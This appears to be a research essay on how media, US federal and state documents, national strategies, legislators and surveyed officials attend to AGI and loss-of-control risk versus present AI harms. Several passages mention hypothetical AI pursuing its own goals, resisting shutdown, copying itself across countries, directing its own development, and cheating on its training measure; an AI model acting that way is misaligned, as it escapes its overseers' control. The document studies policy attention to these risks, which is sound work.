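### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that works for communications departments. Its *Hype, hope or harm* analysed about 12,000 articles from 500 major outlets for 2025. The results are the best evidence for the complaint, because loss of human oversight was the leading AI risk in that year's coverage. The trade publication Marketing-Interactive wrote that the media focused heavily on an abstract "loss of human control".

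However, it was the leading item within a minority of the coverage, since opportunities made up 72% of the mentions that CARMA classed as either opportunity or risk. "Oversight" is also a broad term. It would cover systems that aren't AGI, such as one that cut off people's welfare payments without a human checking its decisions.

By the first half of 2026, coverage had become more negative and the worries in it more concrete. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports CARMA's results for 6,006 articles. The share with a negative tone had risen from 13% to 28%, and risks made up 33% of mentions, up from 28%. Cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance had overtaken loss of oversight. The most common reason for distrust in the coverage was job losses (20%), followed by misinformation (19%) and cybercrime (18%). AI operating beyond human oversight accounted for 13%.

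CARMA also tracked 16 recurring storylines, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control". Neither was among the four most prominent, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race.

Executives supplied more than half of the commentary on AI in the same articles, and academics 14%. The most prominent executives were Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build frontier models. According to Sanchis, Amodei warned of catastrophic risk, but chief executives as a group produced the most positive coverage of any type of commentator. Much of what the public hears about advanced AI therefore probably comes from people with a product to sell, and a count of harms would largely not show this.

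### How a rare topic fills the front pages

CARMA's figures stop in June 2026. On 8 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving because he feared that AI systems able to improve themselves could destroy humanity. By the next day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described extinction as a mainstream subject.

A topic can be rare over three years and still dominate the news for weeks, because an average doesn't show timing. The 27-country study counted about 1,180 articles on existential risk, or roughly 35 a month across more than 150 outlets. If 300 of them had appeared in a single month, there would have been ten a day, enough to make extinction seem like the main AI story, and the study would still have reported 7.24%.

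A burst of coverage like this needs fresh news to continue, and in September every reaction to the story provided some. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) set out the order of events. Coxon accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science then put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. By Wednesday afternoon, members of Congress from both parties had joined in, and a Senate briefing was planned for the following week. On Thursday, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

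Audience sizes also varied widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with earlier resignations over safety. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in its first 48 hours. Views on a social network are a crude measure of attention and are not a count of news articles. But a study that weights all articles equally would count a report on Sharma's resignation the same as a report on Coxon's.

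The warnings were so alike that their content can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had changed between them. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos poll 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Many people were already angry about electricity bills and jobs when Coxon's warning arrived. If this explanation is right, anger about present harms helped a warning about future ones spread. It fits the timing, but nobody has tested it, and a single surge is weak evidence.

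Lichtenberg's other explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People judge a claim partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each repetition makes it seem more plausible and prompts more people to repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the September surge is no evidence for or against what Coxon said. Judging by what comes to mind easily may also explain the belief that the press is obsessed with extinction, because people remember a week of front pages about the end of humanity much better than three years of articles about privacy and jobs.

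## What counts of laws and strategies show

The largest count of topics in government documents covers federal documents in the United States. AI with goals of its own is a rare subject in them, but so are inequality, job quality and environmental damage. This only partly fits the usual account of the gap, which implies that official texts should cover present harms thoroughly and almost never mention AI that escapes human control.

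### How the federal count works

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, runs AGORA, an archive of laws, bills, regulations, executive orders and other official texts that deal directly with AI. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative sorted more than 1,000 of these documents by risk, industry and several other categories. Hung and colleagues selected the 684 US federal documents in that collection whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

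A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the sorting. It scored every document on each of the 24 risks that the experts in the MIT survey had rated:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures.
- 3 if it sets out explicit measures against the risk with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

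A document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a document that sets up an oversight board does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it also describes how oversight might fail.

Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of the documents mentioning it that scored 3. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, the risk at the centre of most AGI warnings, appears in 38 documents, which gives a breadth of 5.6%. Ten of the 38 contain detailed measures, which gives a depth of 26%. About one in 68 of the federal AI documents therefore contains detailed measures on this risk.

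Ten of the 24 risks show the range:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
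| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |

### Present harms that Washington also neglects

Federal documents mention the security of AI systems almost nine times as often as AI that pursues its own goals, privacy nearly five times as often, and discrimination more than twice as often. So far, these counts fit the usual account.

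In the lower half of the table, environmental harm and toxic content, a category that includes child sexual abuse material, each appear in as many documents as AI with its own goals. Inequality and job quality appear in two fewer, although economic risks were in a quarter of the news articles on AI harms. Ten documents contain detailed measures on AI with its own goals. At most ten contain detailed measures on inequality, environmental harm and power centralisation combined, and none contain them on the devaluation of human work.

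Dangerous capabilities appear in more documents than discrimination does. The category includes skills that criminals could exploit, so an official can worry about it without believing in AGI. Some documents probably mention both dangerous capabilities and AI with its own goals, so depending on the overlap, between 123 and 161 documents (18 to 24% of the total) mention at least one. This is a minority, but too many to conclude that Washington has ignored the power of AI models.

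A simple split between near-term and distant risks therefore describes the federal documents poorly. Hung and colleagues suggest instead that officials pay more attention to risks that match an established area of regulation, such as privacy and system security, and tend to pass over harms that are complex, indirect or cumulative, or that nobody is clearly responsible for preventing. The neglected group would include both a machine that resists its operators and a slow decline in the quality of jobs. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same counts it is meant to explain, so it still needs a separate test.

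The federal documents also differ from the experts' ranking in a way that has little to do with AGI. Experts in the MIT survey placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks, but only 21 federal documents mention it, one of them in detail. Competitive dynamics, also in the experts' top five, appears in 251. That count may be too high, because the model could easily have included documents that call for America to win the AI race but don't mention that the race might make systems less safe.

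### Rules for government itself

Hung and colleagues also counted which parts of the economy the documents mention. National security appears in 415 documents and public administration in 392, and in each group more than two thirds discuss the subject in detail. Health care appears in 170 and finance in 93. Much federal policy on the uses of AI therefore concerns the government's own use of it, in its offices and in defence, and a rule for private employers, like the Illinois law on video interviews, is not typical.

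To find which industries get less attention than their risks justify, the team rescaled the experts' vulnerability ratings from 1–5 to 0–1, then subtracted the share of documents on each risk that mention the industry. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a score of 1 or close to it, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. The team then combined the gaps for all 24 risks, giving extra weight to large ones. Finance had the largest combined gap, and public administration had one of the smallest.

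The scores are useful only for ranking industries, because nearly every industry has a gap. Nobody would expect every document on fraud to mention every business that fraud can hurt. The study's appendix also swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons, so it is unclear which risk appears in 160 documents and which in 112. The 20% figure for finance could be affected too.

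### What the archive leaves out

The archive excludes most laws that apply to AI but do not mention it. A bank that uses software to refuse loans must still obey laws against lending discrimination, and a swindler who uses a cloned voice is still committing fraud. These older laws cover many present harms, but hardly any were written to deal with a machine that resists shutdown. The table therefore probably understates the government's effort against present harms relative to its effort against loss of control.

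The counts also omit classified documents, which may bias them in the opposite direction. Defence and intelligence agencies are the most likely to study dangerous capabilities, and they have good reason not to publish their findings.

The count also gives very different documents equal weight. A single section of a flood-forecasting law, which lists AI as a possible research subject for fellows at the National Weather Service, counts as much as a major executive order. Bills that never passed count as much as laws in force, which is why Hung and colleagues describe their results as a measure of attention in documents. Even a detailed provision in an enacted law is not evidence that any agency enforces it.

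The counts also depend on the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the project chose after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which presents an earlier version of the results, notes that the model interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for that count to be usable. This risk ranks second in the federal study, with 267 documents, and that count deserves the same suspicion. More generally, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that commercial language models score AI legislation differently depending on the prompt and the model. A difference of two documents, like the one between AI with its own goals and inequality, therefore means nothing, but the difference between 332 and 38 is too large for scattered errors to explain.

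### Why 5.6% and 7.24% are not comparable

Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the news articles on AI harms in the 27-country study, and AI pursuing its own goals appears in 5.6% of the federal documents. The two percentages have different denominators, and changing the denominators can reverse which percentage is higher, so officials do not necessarily lag behind journalists.

The federal figure is a share of all 684 documents, whether or not they mention any risk, while the news figure is a share of only the articles that reported some harm from AI. As a share of all the AI articles in that study, the news figure falls below 3%, well under the 5.6% for federal documents.

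The alternative is to leave out the federal documents that mention no risk. Hung and colleagues do not say how many would remain, but at least 332 must, because that many mention system security. The share that mention AI with its own goals would then be between 5.6% (38 of 684) and 11.4% (38 of 332). The news figure of 7.24% is within that range, so the comparison can't show whether officials or journalists pay more attention to the subject.

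The categories do not match either. The news category covered extinction and loss of control, while the federal category includes less dramatic failures, such as a system learning to cheat on the measure used to train it. A long bill also has more room than a short news story to mention a risk in passing.

The second news study by Allaham and colleagues used the MIT categories, so its results can be roughly compared with the federal counts for one broad group of risks, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This group appeared in 20.0% of American articles on AI harms. At least 38% of the federal documents mention it, since 261 of them mention unreliable performance, one of the risks in the group. The federal share covers all the documents, including those that mention no risk, and leaving those out would only raise it. American officials seem to write about technical failure more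 often than American journalists do, although this may be partly because the federal documents are longer. Most of what the officials write about is ordinary unreliability rather than AI pursuing its own goals.

### What state committees told their governments

US states have passed more AI laws than Congress, and many first set up committees to study the subject. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states and analysed reports from the 18 that had published any. The reports are advisory, but they show what policymakers considered before legislating.

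The researchers identified nine areas that the reports discussed, such as health, education and government services. For each area, they gave a report 0 points if it did not mention AI's benefits, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. They scored risks the same way. With 18 reports, the highest possible total was 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. Benefits scored higher than risks in every area, and no report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

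This was not because the committees saw themselves as promoters of AI. Fifteen of the 18 listed responsible governance among their aims, while 11 listed economic growth. But industry was well represented among the people they heard from. In New Jersey, 19 of 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

When the committees did discuss risks, they fit the usual account of the gap more closely than federal officials did. Nine of the 18 reports mentioned that AI can work worse for some groups than for others, and eight mentioned inequality or worse jobs. Two mentioned dangerous capabilities, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Environmental harm was an exception among present harms, since only three reports mentioned it.

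Jobs appear in 44% of the state reports and 5.3% of the federal documents. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of document. A committee asked to survey AI as a whole has reason to discuss employment, while the drafters of a federal bill on military procurement do not. The constitutional division of responsibilities may also matter, since states run schools and benefit offices but not the military.

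Migineishvili and colleagues compared the 18 reports with the research papers in the MIT AI Risk Repository. None of the reports mentions AI with its own goals, while 48% of the papers do. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the papers are catalogues of risks, whereas the committees also had to discuss workforce training and chatbots for public services. Even so, lack of space is unlikely to explain a complete absence from 18 reports, some of them up to 100 pages long. One report dates from 2020 and the others from 2023 or later, so most of the committees were writing after the public letters about extinction.

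### Development first in African strategies

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They read each document in full and rated its emphasis on development and on safety.

All 14 strategies rated high on development. Nigeria's government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to become a hub for the continent. Only Nigeria and Morocco rated high on safety. Six countries rated low on it: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia.

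Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" safety, which covers harms from existing systems, from "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic accountability and advanced systems with goals of their own. The safety passages in the strategies overwhelmingly concerned proximate issues: disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Some of these harms have already affected African politics. During Kenya's 2022 elections, doctored audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions.

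The structural category combines concerns that discussion of AGI often separates. A government could worry about dependence on foreign technology companies but not about machines that resist control. Kenya's strategy, for instance, identifies "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems, and both sound at least partly structural. The ratings also depend on the judgement of two readers, who want African governments to pay more attention to advanced AI. Another pair might have rated some items differently, but they would probably still have found universal enthusiasm for development and uneven attention to safety.

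### Europe, Asia and the rest of the world

The nearest equivalent for Europe and Asia is a worldwide count. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national strategies available in English and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They recorded goals, methods and principles, and counted how many national strategies contained each:

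| Element | Strategies out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Nearly every government promises ethical AI, but fewer than a third make human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin see a risk of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt the language of ethics without matching commitments. Concern about present harms can therefore be widespread but shallow. Similarly, most US federal documents give a risk only a few sentences.

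National governments in the European Union share the European Commission's aims for skills, investment and leadership in AI. They mention human rights and national security as goals more often than the Commission's strategy does, but put less weight on diversity and inclusion. There is no separate result for Asia.

The count also can't show how many governments discuss loss of control, because Faveri and Bhasin had no category for AI safety and suggest adding one in future work. Of the 74 strategies, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT had much chance to influence policy. The count treats updated strategies as separate documents and leaves out strategies not available in English. It also excludes laws such as the EU's AI Act, so a country could have strict rules for powerful models that its old strategy doesn't mention.

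### Adoption and safety in Canada's 2026 strategy

Canada published one of the earliest national AI strategies in 2017 and released a new one on 4 June 2026. By then it had no comprehensive AI law in prospect. Its first attempt at one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, ended in January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026).

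*Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) cites a review of 84 earlier federal and provincial AI initiatives in Canada. Most dealt with industry, research and public administration, and few dealt with education or the workforce. The new strategy puts much more emphasis on both, with free AI training for everyone and up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people.

The most ambitious target in the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled *AI for All*, is to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The first of the strategy's six pillars, however, is protection. Much of it concerns present harms, with promises of new privacy and online safety laws, safer chatbots, and legal tools against deepfakes. The government also plans to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians from cyber and national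 security threats posed by advanced systems. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is to receive $50 million to track emerging risks, carry out technical research and evaluate models.

*Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) puts the total spending at $2.3 billion. The safety institute gets $50 million, about 2% of the total, and a programme to help artists and other creators use AI gets the same amount. Turning AI research into commercial products gets $130 million. Spending is an imperfect guide to priorities, since a privacy law costs a government very little and a supercomputer costs a great deal. Still, the budget gives a very different impression of the strategy than the order of its pillars does.

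The Government of Canada argues for AI safety largely as a way to increase adoption. "Trust is not a brake on innovation", it writes, because people will not use technology they think is dangerous. Its strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity under the heading of a "major adoption gap", where the government names low literacy and low trust as the main obstacles to wider use.

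## What legislators say in speeches, hearings and interviews

Many people shape a law or strategy, so it shows little about what any one politician believes. A member of Congress who thinks machines may soon become smarter than humans can say so without winning a vote or securing funding. If politicians care about AGI, their concern should appear first in what they say.

### About 20 members of Congress

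In January 2026 an analyst writing online as zroe1 tried to find out what every member of the US Congress thought about AI. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) carried a reading of the results. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a danger to humanity as a whole, and how much competition with China drove their views on AI.

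Roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously. For 151 others, Claude found no substantial quotation about AI at all. The published list names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent, so taking AGI seriously did not depend on party. The members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats. In both parties, most members who discussed AI were thinking about China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to treat rivalry with China as the only issue that mattered.

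The quotations deserve more trust than the scores. The analyst checked every quotation in the published list and many others, and found few errors. The analyst only spot-checked the scores and called them noisy. Nobody has compared them with human ratings of the same members, so their error rate is unknown.

"Taking AGI seriously" is also a loose category. Only three of the quotations printed beside the 21 names mention AGI. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, is listed with a remark that winning in AI matters as much as having the world's reserve currency, which doesn't show that he had considered AGI. The evidence for Dan Crenshaw of Texas is a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on extinction risk from AI. The count would also miss a member who had discussed AGI only in closed briefings. It is good enough to show that these members were a small minority in January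 2026, before the September warnings drew in more of their colleagues, but not whether there were ten of them or forty.

### Three fears on one list

The members on the list agree that AI will be very powerful but agree on little else. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, fears that humans will lose control of AI, which he expects to become a new species more intelligent than us. When our own ancestors met an earlier species, Sherman said, "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, fears that the United States will fall behind China, in which case "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, worries more that people will lose their jobs and sense of meaning, and has warned that democracy could collapse under "the economic and the spiritual impacts" of advanced AI.

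These fears call for different policies. Sherman's is a reason to test systems before release or to slow down, while Mace's is a reason to speed up. Murphy's would lead to labour policy, which someone classifying laws might count as addressing present harms, even though the worry is about advanced AI. By the analyst's labels, about half of the 21 members are clearly concerned with safety, and seven are concerned mainly or only with China. The number of members who take AGI seriously is therefore a poor measure of how many would restrain it.

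### Two races in one hearing

The same politician often holds more than one of these fears. At *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said the machines were a form of AGI, then said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". Within two sentences he had moved from an AI that no one controls, like the machines in the film, to an AI that Beijing controls. He then returned to the first fear, saying that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe."

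One of the witnesses, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, said that the United States was in two races with China. The first was the familiar contest to use AI for commercial and military advantage. The second was the race towards superintelligence, which Beall described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of a superintelligence whoever built it. Beall said that the United States should win the first race outright, but should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing about limiting the risks if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

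Most members again treated the separate races as one. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and called for urgency like that of the Manhattan Project. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", then asked whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, agreed with Johnson that too much attention to safety could slow the country down.

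Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, asked what red line China must not cross. Beall named AI that could take over its own development and build its successors, which he said would be dangerous in any country. Moran agreed that this was a critical line and ended by saying America had to win the race. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, distinguished the two dangers most clearly, asking whether a loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Time had run out, so she asked for written answers.

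Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, welcomed the hearing as a display of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", while admitting that this might be wishful thinking. Because the committee was set up to watch China, the hearing is weak evidence of how often Congress as a whole links AGI to rivalry with China. It is better evidence of how the two are linked, because it shows that a member can sincerely fear losing control of AI and conclude that America should reach AGI first.

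The bills announced at the hearing suggest that fear of Chinese and Russian AI was easier to act on than fear of AGI itself. Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi was still working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

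### Who testified to the Senate

Legislators get some of their ideas about AI from witnesses, and committees choose the witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach grouped passages from the hearings by theme, looking for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared.

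Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. By Leach's own list, eight of the 21 came from technology companies and had no other label. Another five combined industry with research or had left it, such as William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI. The rest were four academics, three media executives and lobbyists, and New Hampshire's secretary of state. No trade union appeared. Industry was clearly the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. (The text also gives industry "ten of sixteen" participants, which does not match the list.)

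Three assumptions went mostly unchallenged:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped that it would one day help to cure cancer but said that current systems could not yet do so. At a later hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat.
- Nobody can stop it. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", and a witness from the chipmaker Nvidia used the same image.
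- American companies must lead, because their AI will carry American values and China's will not.

The belief that AI is unstoppable is the most directly relevant to AGI. Senator Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause in development, the main policy that people alarmed by AGI were asking for, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach's inference that industry shaped what senators thought possible may be right, but the evidence is thin. Senators could have believed in innovation and in rivalry with China long before the hearings, and Leach does not compare what they said there with what they had said before. The most extravagant promise, that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Leach alone coded the testimony and regards much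 of the case for AI as hype, which may have made Leach too ready to count optimism as an industry talking point.

Testifying to senators, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for the kind of law that critics of the gap complain about. She urged them to regulate specific uses of AI while "not regulating the technology itself". Such rules put many of the duties on the customer, so a company that sells AI has a reason to prefer them.

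### AI and jobs in 33 parliaments

If legislators neglect AGI because present concerns take up their time, those concerns, including familiar ones such as jobs, should fill their debates. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Germany, India, Brazil, Kenya and Japan. They searched for AI terms in many languages, found 19,411 candidates, and used a language model to select the 5,317 that connected AI with work.

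That is about one speech in 285. The share of AI speeches that mentioned work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2026, but the topic still made up well under 1% of debate. The study did not count speeches on AGI. However, nearly any such speech would contain an AI term, and the search for those terms was deliberately broad, so at most about one speech in 80 can have concerned AGI.

When speakers proposed a response to AI's effects on work, it was usually to encourage the technology:

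| Response | Share of responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Infrastructure, support for firms |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, limits on surveillance |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income |

Parties of all kinds raised the subject at similar rates but disagreed about whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers. Liberal, conservative and Christian-democratic parties mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86% of theirs. So did the radical right, although earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally. Parties in government were somewhat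 more optimistic than those in opposition. Calls for regulation were often about something other than job losses, and the largest share, 36%, concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media.

These results are better supported than the scores for Congress. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of 538 speeches. It agreed with a second coder on 85.8% of 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Chueri and Törnberg warn that speech does not measure enacted policy. They counted only speeches from full sittings of lower or single chambers, which leaves out committee hearings and upper houses.

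### Superintelligence in the House of Lords

Britain's unelected upper house, the House of Lords, held two debates on advanced AI in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). A warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, prompted that debate. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the warning, which concerned autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

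Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, from the governing Labour Party, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. The government answered that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026). On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He mentioned the AI Security Institute, which assesses serious risks, and then, in the version on Westminster Brief, moved on to economic growth, public sector efficiency and the 38 of 50 commitments in its AI plan that the government had met. Most of his answer did not depend on when superintelligence might arrive.

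Some of this activity reflects good organising. Lord Hunt thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament), as did another speaker (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Berger leads a ControlAI campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed it, probably under a tenth of the two houses. Speakers who receive a campaign's help can still be sincere. A former Defence Secretary, retiring from the Lords, wrote in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that superintelligent AI was a threat on the scale of nuclear war. But a well-briefed group of lawmakers can make a concern look more common in Parliament than it is.

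Speech can show that politicians know about a subject and think it respectable enough to raise. It shows that some members of Congress and the Lords have heard the case about AGI and find it persuasive, but not how much they would give up to act on it. A peer who calls for a moratorium does not have to find the money for inspectors or explain the decision to an investor, as a minister might. Silence is just as hard to interpret, since a legislator may stay quiet about AGI because they don't believe the case or because voters ask about other issues, such as rent.

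### What officials say in confidence

Surveys record what officials say without a public audience. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. 52% of officials felt inadequately informed.

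People who work on national security gave much more dramatic answers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners between April and July. Of these, 87% had worked or still worked for the US government, and 17% of that group had experience in Congress, as members, as staff or in its support agencies. The median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2032. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%.

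The date is much earlier than the expert forecasts of around 2050, but AGI here meant human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, without the Forecasting Research Institute's extra conditions. The sample also leans towards people already interested in AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and 85% of respondents dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey. Many respondents thought their own colleagues were badly behind, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

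Even this group worried more about misuse of AI than about loss of control. Asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Only 39% chose people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, the option closest to loss of control. Respondents could take loss of control seriously without ranking it among the top three threats, because an AI can escape control without killing anyone, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

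A few respondents rejected the terms themselves. "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote. Another argued that the government could keep improving its AI for national security whether or not AGI was coming, which is close to what the White House committee had concluded in 2016.

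## Why governments concentrate on present uses

Disbelief in AGI can't fully explain why governments concentrate on present uses, because a minister can expect AGI within a few years and still spend most of the week on other things. Lord Leong's reply about superintelligence in the House of Lords, for example, was mostly about the economy and public services. The way governments work may explain more. Some researchers think governments are right to focus on present uses. Others say AI companies promote AGI to keep regulators away from the products they already sell.

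### Ministries, victims and definitions

Governments divide their work by subject. A health ministry handles diagnostic software and a labour committee handles hiring tools, but no ministry is responsible for a machine that could do every job. If this division explains the neglect of AGI, officials should also be neglecting nearer risks that no agency is clearly responsible for. The counts of US federal documents support this only in part. Privacy and computer security, which have established regulators, come up often. But job quality and environmental damage come up about as rarely as AI that pursues its own goals, even though the federal government has a Labor Department and an Environmental Protection Agency.

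Dividing responsibility for AI among existing authorities works well enough for most uses. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on global AI governance, notes that AI mostly changes activities those authorities already cover, whereas space travel opened up new territory. Global risks are harder to handle this way. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, traces them to interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. Older rules, such as arms control, dealt with separate technologies or actors. An AI agent that copies itself onto computers in 20 countries has no obvious regulator, unlike a biased hiring program.

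Courts normally require a person who sues to show an injury and trace it to whoever caused it. A rejected job applicant may be able to do that, but the potential victims of a future disaster can't. If legislators think the same way, they should write their most detailed rules for harms with identifiable victims. The evidence for this is mixed. Federal documents on discrimination contain detailed measures unusually often, and those on the concentration of power hardly ever do. But documents on AI with its own goals contain them about as often as documents on privacy, which this explanation would not predict. Governments also sometimes act before anyone is injured. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants that have never had a serious accident.

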